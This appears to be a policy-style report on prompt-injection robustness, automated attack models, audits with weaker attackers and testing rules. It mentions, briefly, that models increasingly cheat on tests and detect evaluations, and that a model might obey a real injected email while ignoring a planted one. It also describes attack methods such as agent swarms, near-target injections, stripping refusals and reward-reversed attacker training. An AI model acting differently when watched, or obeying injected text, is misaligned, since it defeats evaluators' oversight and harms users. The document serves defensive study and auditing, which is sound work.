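The retrained model became much better at several biology tests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored below o3 on the other three. In hacking it barely improved and stayed below o3. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. OpenAI's safety advisers judged that the retrained versions were below the company's "High" danger level in both fields, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed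 to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

The main barrier for a smaller developer is cost, though OpenAI's test also required specialist data and the company's best training methods. The seven-figure budget is the amount the imagined adversary could spend, and OpenAI hasn't said what its own test cost. Even OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain the rival open-weight models it used for comparison, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those could become.

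A cheaper version of the test might still be worthwhile. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which a small developer could do without training the model to be an expert. It would miss some of what a well-funded attacker could achieve, but it would be far more informative than counting how often the released model refuses.

Borrowing GPT-Red would not solve this problem, because GPT-Red searches for harmful inputs and does not change the target's parameters. A developer that can't run the retraining test itself needs computing power, data and people who know how to do it. A public institute could supply these without owning an attack model.

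### Closed and open-weight models compared

Closed models have generally resisted injections better than open-weight ones, with some large exceptions. The broadest comparison using human attackers comes from the contest that OpenAI later replayed with GPT-Red, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in late 2025. A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. For example, an injected email might get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

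Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attack attempts succeeding. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, an open-weight model from China, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from Google that did worst. Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded and replayed them on every model. About 53% worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, but only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5.

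CAISI measured a similar gap, twelvefold, between DeepSeek's model and leading American ones, but Gemini's result in the contest shows how much such a ratio depends on which American models the testers choose.

By late 2026, simple tests barely distinguished the best models from one another. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which a message posing as the user asks the agent to do something for the attacker first. The wording is not adapted to the model. The attack succeeded in 0.0% of episodes against Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 0.1% against GLM-5.3, all Chinese open-weight models. It succeeded in 3.1% against Beam and 32.5% against the older gpt-oss-120b.

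The same three Chinese models did very badly against an attacker that adapts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an attacker built from 16 cooperating agents. The agents work in pairs, test injections on the target, and share notes and their best attempts. The agents had up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. In a typical scenario, a user books a chemistry tutor and the injection is meant to make the assistant record someone's blood pressure. The researchers chose harmless goals so they could measure whether a model obeys text it shouldn't trust separately from whether it recognises a crime.

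Another test, *On Task, Off Track* (2026), compares fixed malicious goals with "near-target" attacks, which aim for an incorrect outcome close to the one the user wanted. The table combines its results on a common set of agent tasks with those from Google's swarm when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's best model.

| Target | Weights | Fixed goal, within three tries | Near-target and incorrect, within three tries | Google's swarm, within 320 queries |
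|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 1.5% | 7.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 2.3% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | Not tested | Not tested | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 1.5% | 10.9% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Not tested | Not tested | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1.5% | 16.4% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 4.4% | 27.6% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 5.9% | 32.2% | 99% |

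The percentages are attack success rates, so lower is better. Only Gemini 4 Argon resisted the swarm in most scenarios, and the closed Gemini 3.6 Flash did no better than the open-weight models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained against GPT-Red, was about as vulnerable to near-target attacks as DeepSeek's model. It did better when the near-target outcome was harmful. Those attacks succeeded within three tries 5.7% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8.3% against DeepSeek's model and 12.8% against GLM-5.3.

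Google's results probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. A model that would record a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send a stranger a password. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini. A smaller test used malicious goals, kept those defences on and allowed 25 queries per scenario. In that test, a version of their attacker driven by GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only six of 80 scenarios. Too many conditions changed to tell which one did most to lower the attacker's success.

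### How much of the gap comes from attackers

Model size explains little of the difference. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), a study of AI systems that read safety notices for pilots, tested the same injections on seven open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. On each model, including the two largest, between 53% and 64% of the injections succeeded. The study had no matched control, so this is only a rough indication.

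General ability doesn't explain much either. In the 2025 contest, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored similarly on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, the correlation between ability and vulnerability was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more.

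The attacker is one part of training, along with the data, the developer's priorities and the share of the computing budget that goes to safety. The best evidence on the attacker alone is OpenAI's small comparison of three attackers, in which the self-play attacker produced the most robust defender. So training against a weaker attacker produces a less robust defender, at least for direct injections and a small OpenAI model. The improvement in GPT-5.6 is harder to attribute to the attacker because OpenAI changed other things too.

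I think lack of effort explains the Chinese open-weight models' weaknesses more than lack of a strong attacker does. Their developers didn't need GPT-Red to find these weaknesses, because Google's swarm still broke all three models in more than 90% of scenarios when it used a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 150 queries per scenario.

The swarm also worked without a Google model, breaking Gemini 3.6 Flash in 91% of scenarios when Kimi K3 ran it. Nobody has published results for Kimi K3 attacking itself, but since it is about as easy to attack as Gemini 3.6 Flash, its developer could probably collect thousands of working injections with a model it already owns. The developer would then need computing power to train the model on them, and would have to check that it still does its ordinary work.

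Results for DeepSeek's recent models suggest that a developer can make quick progress against simple attacks. In Reflection's test, the fixed message succeeded in 17.9% of episodes against DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.0% against V4.1 Flash. The drop may reflect training on known attacks, though DeepSeek could have changed other things. But the swarm broke V4.1 Flash almost every time, as one would expect if the model had learned to recognise little beyond familiar injections.

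A strong attacker becomes important once a model resists weak ones. Against Gemini 4 Argon, swarms run by three weaker Gemini models found no successful attacks in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries. Swarms run by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in about 3% of scenarios, and those run by Argon itself in 13%. If a developer had a target that robust and only a Flash model to attack it, it would have almost no successful attacks to train on. It would have to stop improving the model while a stronger attacker could still break it.

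An open-weight developer should probably use cheap attackers first and borrow a strong one when the cheap ones stop finding many new weaknesses. Borrowing GPT-Red today would also help, perhaps by getting the developer to the same point faster, but much of its running time would go to finding weaknesses that a free model could find.

Reflection, for example, borrowed attack data from Gray Swan for part of Beam's training, and hired the company's attacker, Shade, to test the model during development. Shade could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few individual attempts worked, but it still succeeded at least once in most scenarios. Reflection published no version of Beam trained without Gray Swan's data, so outsiders can't measure what the data contributed. Shade had also trained its injections against Claude models, and might have found more that worked if it had trained them against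 Beam.

Reflection had plenty of computing power. It used about 10,500 of NVIDIA's newest chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, mostly to improve Beam's abilities. It also trained a separate copy of the model for safety and merged the two. Safety tasks made up 5% of the mixture in that copy's reinforcement learning. Reflection may have had good reasons to keep this share small, since refusals of harmless requests rose along with refusals of harmful ones during its training. But the small share means that access to a better attacker is only one of the things that could make the next Beam more resistant.

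To separate these causes, someone could harden two copies of one open-weight model with the same tasks and computing budget, training one against an attacker built from Kimi K3 and the other against GPT-Red. A third attacker, unrelated to either, would then test both copies. If they did about equally well, small developers would have little to gain from borrowing GPT-Red.

### Whether attacks carry over

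A small developer might not need to borrow an attacker if it could train on attacks that someone else's had already found. But many of GPT-Red's early attacks on one defender failed on others, which is discouraging, though Wallace and colleagues don't give an overall rate.

The results of the 2025 contest are more encouraging for vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Opus 4.5, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. An attack that gets past strong training apparently exploits a weakness that many models share, while a crude attack works only on models that haven't been trained to resist it.

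These findings are consistent if attackers can succeed in two ways. GPT-Red's early attacker searched for weaknesses specific to each defender, whereas the few people who beat Opus 4.5 seem to have found more general ones. The contest may also make attacks look more transferable than they are, since contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

A shared pool would therefore help open-weight developers most if it contained attacks on the best closed models. Those attacks are scarce, and their owners share them cautiously. Only 44 of the attacks in the contest's replay had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5, enough for a test but far too few for training. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the British and American institutes everything. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen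 because they had failed on every closed model. This protects users of closed models, but outside developers get the attacks they are least likely to learn anything new from.

Google's swarm provides the clearest evidence for live use. Its agents can start with a library of strategies that worked on an older Gemini model. The researchers attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with and without this library, allowing 150 queries per scenario:

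| What the attacker knew | Success when Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked | Success when Gemini 4 Argon attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies | 9% | 65% |
| A fixed library from earlier runs | 27% | 66% |
| Nothing at first, then whatever worked on this target | 39% | 95% |

The library of old attacks tripled the weaker attacker's success but made almost no difference to the stronger one. Both did best when they could learn from new successes against the model they were attacking. Old attacks can therefore make up for some of a weak attacker's lack of skill, but live practice against the target model helps more. The experiment measured only how well the attacks worked, so it doesn't prove that a defender trained on live attacks would improve by a similar amount.

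Training against a live attacker also keeps the attacks suited to the model as it changes, whereas a model learns little from a fixed set of attacks once it resists them all.

### Sharing the tasks and keeping the attacker

OpenAI has published a training set that allows live attacks but does not include an attacker. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) built the set, described in *IH-Challenge*, to teach models which instructions take priority. The model's maker comes first, then the company using the model, then the user, and finally text returned by tools such as a web search.

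Each task has an instruction from a high-priority source, a space for the attack, and a short program that checks the answer. For example, the instruction might ban the word "pixel", and the attack might try to get the model to define it. The tasks are easy apart from the conflict, so a model that fails has usually obeyed the wrong instruction. In some tasks, a harmless request looks forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

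The developer supplies its own attacker, which writes the attacks during training. Guo and colleagues used a model without safety guardrails that, like GPT-Red, revised its messages after each attempt. They never trained it to attack, but its attacks still became harder over the course of the defender's training, because the defender improved and the attacker had to search further for something that worked.

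This fairly simple attacker made GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, much more robust:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance on 16 sets of tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| Share of tasks in which paid human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The people also had to make about 52 attempts per task instead of 33. The model's scores on science and maths tests hardly changed, but its answers were preferred slightly less often in comparisons with an older model's.

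A developer without GPT-Red may therefore still get much of the benefit of hardening. An open-weight developer could download the tasks, remove the refusals from a model such as Kimi K3 and use it as the attacker. The developer would lose some of this benefit, because the self-play attacker still produced the best defender when OpenAI compared three attackers using tasks from this set. The published evidence also comes from OpenAI's models and training methods, and most of the tasks concern direct injections, so the gains might be smaller for other models, training methods or types of attack.

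The tasks could also be misused to train an attacker. Guo and colleagues trained one by reversing the reward, so that a model scored points whenever the defender broke its instructions. The attacker started as a version of GPT-5 without refusals, and its success against the hardened GPT-5-Mini rose steadily. A criminal group could do the same with an open-weight model, but it would still need the skill and computing power, and its attacker would learn mainly to break simple rules. Publishing the tasks therefore seems much less risky than publishing GPT-Red.

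### Limits on what an agent may do

Some researchers think developers should rely less on hardening, because no model is yet immune. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict an agent's powers and stop untrusted text from deciding its next action. Kurakin and colleagues, whose employer has one of the most robust models, also argue for several layers of defence.

A limit on an agent's actions works whether or not the attacker is stronger than any the developer tested. Beam now runs a vending business in Reflection's New York office under rules enforced by Andon Labs, which caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers. A prompt injection might cause Beam to try to send someone $10,000, but the transfer couldn't go through without that approval. A small company can set up a rule like this without an attack model or a training run.

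The limit has to be set correctly, however. The $0.50 price that GPT-Red got from Andon Labs' earlier vending agent was the lowest the system allowed, so the business could lose nearly the whole value of the item even though the rule worked as written. Limits also make agents less useful. An email assistant that needs approval for every message saves its owner less time, and people who approve a hundred harmless messages a day may stop reading them.

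Near-target attacks are particularly hard to stop this way because the agent does something it has permission to do. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, including one about a contract deadline. A rule could protect messages from certain senders, but nobody can write a rule for every important email, so the model has to detect that the instruction came from an untrusted source.

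Adding instructions or a second model protects a model with fewer resources. Reflection's software for running agents includes a short policy instructing the model to treat text from tools as information, never as orders. In Reflection's test with the fixed message, this policy cut successful attacks on Inkling 1T, another open-weight model, from 43.4% to 1.1%, and on gpt-oss-120b from 32.5% to 5.2%. Neither model lost much ability to do ordinary tasks. An attacker that adapts might get around the policy, and Reflection doesn't claim that the policy would stop one.

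Such additions help less once a model is robust. Guo and colleagues found that several of them improved the original GPT-5-Mini, but after the model was hardened, they improved it less and reduced its ability more, and some made it easier to attack. A monitor that checked each answer was more useful against human attackers, cutting their success rate from 11.7% to 7.1% of tasks.

The main weakness of all these protections for an open-weight developer is that somebody else has to put them in place. Reflection can build its policy into its own software, but a company that downloads Beam and runs it in other software has to add the policy itself, along with any spending caps and approvals. If it doesn't, its only protection against injections is whatever resistance Reflection trained into the weights.

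## What an audit with a weaker attacker can show

If an auditor gets an email assistant to obey one hidden instruction, the assistant has a weakness, even if the attack was crude. If every attack fails, the assistant may be robust, or the attacker may be too weak to break it. So the value of a clean result depends on how likely the attacker was to find a weakness if there was one.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

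Suppose the auditor makes 3,000 independent attempts on the assistant and none succeeds. If the attacker's true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 failures would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attacker's success rate is below about 0.1%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

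A stronger attacker with a 2% success rate would succeed, on average, 60 times in 3,000 attempts on the same assistant. The auditor's result doesn't rule out such an attacker, and neither would another 3,000 attempts with the weaker one.

In Google DeepMind's swarm test, three weaker Gemini models failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, which puts each model's success rate below about 3%. Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios. An auditor with only those weaker models would have reported no successful attacks.

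The 0.1% limit also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. If the auditor tries 30 versions of an attack on each of 100 tasks, and the versions tend to succeed or fail together, the 3,000 attempts provide little more information than 100 would. The limit is then closer to 3% of tasks.

A company deciding whether to buy the assistant wants to know how likely it is to have a serious weakness. To estimate this, the auditor needs a prior, which is the chance of a serious weakness before the audit, and a detection rate, which is the chance that the audit would find such a weakness. Imagine 1,000 models, half of which have a serious weakness:

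1. An auditor with a 30% detection rate finds 150 of the 500 weak models and passes the other 350.
2. All 500 sound models also pass, assuming that the auditor never reports a weakness that isn't there.
3. Of the 850 models that pass, 350 are weak, or about 41%.

The audit has lowered the chance of a serious weakness from 50% to 41%. With a detection rate of 90%, the auditor would pass only 50 weak models, and the chance would fall to 50 in 550, or about 9%. In general, for a prior *π* and a detection rate *d*, the chance of a weakness after a clean audit is

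*π*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *πd*)

| Chance of a serious weakness before the audit | After a clean audit that would find 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% |

Nobody has measured an auditor's detection rate well enough to fill in such a table for a real model. But the bottom row is probably the most realistic for a new AI agent that nobody has hardened, and in that case even a very good audit leaves a lot of doubt.

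The prior probability that a model has a universal jailbreak may be close to 100%. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. An audit should therefore measure how much effort it takes to find one. "We found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours" is useful to a reader who knows what the auditor's attacker can usually do in that time, since a stronger attacker might need only five hours.

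If criminals use the same public tools as the auditor, as many probably do, a clean result is better evidence that their attacks would fail. But a criminal can keep trying for months and may have a better tool next year.

### The conditions auditors work under

The detection rate depends on testers' time and access as well as on the attacker. In summer 2026, testers told Axios that their testing windows were short, sometimes days instead of weeks, and that their connections were shared and capped.

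Suppose the cap allows 20 attempts an hour, day and night. The auditor can make 10,080 attempts in three weeks, or 1,440 in three days. If they all fail, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is 0.03% after three weeks and 0.21% after three days, which still looks impressive. But an attacker that learns from its failures may need 150 queries for each scenario. It could complete 67 scenarios in three weeks but only nine in three days, or two if three other testers share the connection equally. Short, capped tests therefore favour fixed lists of attacks, which are the easiest for a developer to train against.

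Money is also a problem, because larger tests use more computing power. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models have started to cheat more in tests and to detect when someone is evaluating them. An assistant that recognises a planted email as a test might ignore it but obey a real one, so even an audit with a strong attacker could miss the weakness.

Chan attributes the short windows, limited access and high costs largely to companies granting access voluntarily. A tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to accept three days without complaint. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If auditors publish only when the developer agrees, clean results will be over-represented among published audits.

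### Private testing of GPT-5.6

Some testers get much better conditions. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026, and they tested it for over a month before its July launch. They combined human experts with automated methods and looked mainly for universal jailbreaks.

The testers used a special connection that behaved like the commercial product but also displayed the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. It immediately showed how OpenAI's classifiers (the filters that label dangerous content) had labelled each attempt. A criminal would see only that an answer had stopped halfway. With the labels, a tester can tell whether changing one sentence made the filter more or less likely to flag the attempt, so good access can partly make up for a weak attacker.

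A jailbreak had to produce forbidden answers to several test requests in biology or cybersecurity to count as universal. OpenAI then tried them on longer hacking tasks, because it was most concerned about jailbreaks that let the model work through a whole attack. It fixed everything the four organisations reported before launch.

OpenAI doesn't name the organisations in its account of this work or give the number of jailbreaks they found. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether discoveries were becoming rare by July or the testers ran out of time. If the testers found ten jailbreaks in the first week and none in the last, there are probably few left that their methods could find. If they were still finding three a week, fixing the known ones is little evidence about the rest.

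OpenAI has worked with these testers over many launches. This saves time because they already know its policies and safeguards and can build on attacks from earlier models. But testers who hope to work on the next launch have a commercial reason to keep OpenAI happy. OpenAI may also become so familiar with their methods that its safeguards handle them unusually well.

### Whether outsiders add anything

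Laboratory staff sometimes reply that outsiders are slow and that the people who built a model are much better at elicitation, getting a model to show everything it can do. Outside testing also takes engineers' time, since someone has to keep a test version running while the company is still changing its systems. If the laboratory has already attacked the model with something like GPT-Red, a small firm with free tools may seem unlikely to find anything new.

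The laboratories are probably right that their attackers are better on average, but some of the outsiders' slowness comes from the caps and short windows that the laboratories impose. An auditor that differs from the laboratory can also be useful without being better than it.

Suppose a model starts with 100 serious weaknesses, and the developer finds and fixes 90. An auditor whose methods would find a random 30% of the original 100 should find about three of the ten that remain. A stronger auditor could find 80 of the original 100, but it would find nothing if the developer had already fixed those 80. The weaker auditor is more useful in this case because its methods differ from the developer's.

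The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's own very large search, which shows that a laboratory's search can leave flaws for outsiders to find. A small firm without the institute's staff and access might not do as well.

The argument also applies to using several auditors. If seven auditors each had an independent 30% chance of finding a weakness, at least one would find it about 92% of the time, but if all seven ran the same free scanner, they would do little better than one auditor.

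Independence is also useful because a developer, however skilled at attacking its own model, decides which of its tests to run and publish and has a commercial interest in good results. Even an auditor with a poor attacker can check whether the developer tested the model it sells, counted successes fairly and left out any bad results.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how far readers can rely on an audit. The auditor accepts much of what the company says at the lower levels and looks for deliberate deception at the highest.

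| Level | Length | Access | Attack testing | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off | "Limited" red teaming | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, staff interviews and computing records | "Extensive, targeted" red teaming, and repeats of some of the company's tests | $1 million or more |
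| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and internal processes | Continuous monitoring of the models' behaviour | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus inspections of hardware at short notice | Attacks on the verification systems themselves | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, when the paper was written, AAL-1 was achievable, but AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed technology and organisations that didn't exist yet.

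The levels don't set a minimum strength for the auditor's attacker. "Extensive" describes the amount of red teaming, and an auditor could do a lot of red teaming with a weak attacker. Brundage and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they warn that an AAL-1 audit can miss capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. In their example of an AAL-1 conclusion, three weeks of queries turned up no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader learns how long the auditor had and what access it got, but not how good the auditor is at finding such evidence.

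Greater access raises the detection rate, since an auditor who can study a model's internals or retrain it can learn things that queries would not reveal. But access doesn't guarantee good attacks. An auditor could spend three years inside a company, confirm that every training run was as described, and still not think of the fake chain-of-thought attack. Brundage and colleagues accept that even at AAL-3, unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques would remain. An undiscovered type of prompt injection would be one of these.

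The framework could account for attacker strength without adding new levels. An AAL-1 report could name the attacker and state how well it performs on models with known weaknesses. AAL-2 could also require the auditor to use an attacker at least as good as the best public one. The requirement to repeat some of the company's tests already helps, because an auditor can't repeat a GPT-Red test without some form of access to GPT-Red.

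If an auditor could rent a strong attacker, it would add little to the cost of an audit. A test of 15,000 attempts through a shared service would cost roughly $15,000, which is 5% or less of the estimate for AAL-1, though this leaves out the cost of running the target.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example because the company changes the model or gives it a new tool. Findings should also expire when attacks improve. An email assistant that doesn't change between July and December can still become less safe if someone publishes a much better attacker in October.

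### Four remedies

An auditor without a strong attacker could ask to direct the developer's attacker. The auditor would work at the developer's offices, choose the scenarios and the number of attempts, and watch the attacker run without holding a copy of it. This is the best way to check claims like OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 resists nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The developer could supply a weakened attacker, perhaps by accident. The auditor should therefore try it first on an older model with known results. If GPT-Red did not succeed in about 84% of the contest scenarios against GPT-5.1, something would be wrong with the version or the set-up.

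The developer also shouldn't see the scenarios in advance, or it could train the model on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure test environments that stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's secrets from the other, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Because GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, another laboratory's attacker would be better at finding new weaknesses in it, but few laboratories would willingly let a rival's attack model test their models.

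An auditor could instead inspect the records of attacks that the developer has already run. This costs little and could resolve ambiguities in published figures. For example, OpenAI's figure for indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.77% of attempts, and an auditor could work out the corresponding share of scenarios. The auditor could also recheck a sample of the grading. The main danger is that the developer might show only its best runs, so the auditor could choose records at random and compare them with the company's computing accounts. A search that used 700,000 chip-hours should appear in both. Even complete records would contain only the attacks that the developer thought to try.

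Auditors who bring their own attacker avoid that limit and gain the variety that makes outsiders useful. Their attackers will usually be weaker, so these auditors should ask for the kind of access the four private organisations had, including the filters' labels and the monitor's reasoning. They should also keep some scenarios secret so that the developer can't train the next model on them.

An auditor should publish a measurement of its attacker's strength, whichever attacker it uses. It can collect reference models with known weaknesses, such as older versions that somebody has already broken, and count how many the attacker breaks under the conditions of the audit. OpenAI similarly tests its monitors for GPT-5.6 on difficult examples, and they caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

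Such a measurement would be rough at first. If the attacker broke six of 20 reference models, its detection rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If the audited model had a 50% chance of a serious weakness before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance to between 31% and 47%. Known weaknesses may also be easier to find than unknown ones, so the true chance could be higher. Still, reporting "six of 20" beside "no successful attacks" would make readers much less likely to mistake the result for a guarantee.

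This last remedy should be part of every audit because it doesn't depend on the developer's permission. For a leading laboratory's model, the auditor should also direct the laboratory's attacker to check the laboratory's claims, and bring a different attacker to look for what the laboratory missed. If the laboratory refuses to allow this without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, following Brundage and colleagues' general principle. The auditor could then report that the laboratory's figures remain unverified.

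### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on outside testing. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. A company can follow the code or show in another way that it complies with the AI Act (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign the code.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. A company is exempt if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

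The evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate access. The institute's examples of adequate access include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Most auditors get less than this in practice, but none of these examples is a tool for attacking the model. An evaluator could get everything on the list and still have no attack tool better than a free scanner.

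The exemption for comparably safe models also becomes less reliable as attackers improve. Suppose outsiders test a model in January and find nothing, and the company releases a very similar one in December. If attackers have improved by then, the January result is out of date for both models.

US state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires an outside audit or mentions attack tools. Under the California law, a developer could use an outside evaluator with a very weak attacker and truthfully report that an outsider had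 tested its model.

At the federal level, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Under its four layers, each company should control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, have an independent outsider assess whether they work, and have a board committee oversee everything (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

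In December, the White House announced dates for carrying out the accord. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

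Attack tools don't appear in Mascellino's account of the accord or among the commitments with dates. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with a firm that has no attacker. The January deadline might be a better opportunity to address this, because the signatories have agreed to develop common standards. These could require companies to let their auditors direct in-house attackers and to publish how strong each auditor's attacker is. But the standards cover internal controls, so the companies could also write them without including auditors.

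The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing new models, which it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies in August 2026. It didn't publish the framework, so the public can't check whether it covers attack tools. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). Auditors also can't tell whether their own methods meet the government's standard.

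### Protection for testers

Good-faith testers can look like criminals, because both send thousands of requests for things a model shouldn't do and change their wording when it refuses. OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban an account that repeatedly tries to build attacks that combine several software flaws, or to get usable help with dangerous biology. An automated attacker makes a ban more likely because it makes so many attempts. A tester without an agreement may therefore have to choose between running a weak test and risking a ban that cuts a stronger one short.

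Testers may also face legal trouble. Attacking a commercial model often breaks the company's terms of use, and testing an agent connected to other people's systems might break hacking laws. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and because it concerns security flaws in computers, it may not cover someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

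Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which would legally protect honest research and auditing if the tester follows established good practice. They also want to avoid leaving victims without compensation. The UK institute's July test, in which agents attacked real people, illustrates why the protection needs conditions. A safe harbour should cover a researcher who tests an attack on a simulated inbox, but not one who carelessly connects an attack model to the internet.

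Legal protection wouldn't stop a company from closing a tester's account. Testers also need a promise that the company won't ban them for authorised attacks, or at least a quick way to appeal. OpenAI's trusted-access programmes partly meet this need for verified researchers in cybersecurity and biology, though OpenAI still monitors their use. If the company alone decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics. An independent body that approved testers would reduce this problem, provided companies had to accept its decisions.

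Auditors of open-weight models can run the model on their own computers for as long as they like, and nobody can close their accounts or cap their attempts. A small auditor with a mediocre attacker may therefore be able to test Kimi K3 more thoroughly than it could test GPT-5.6.
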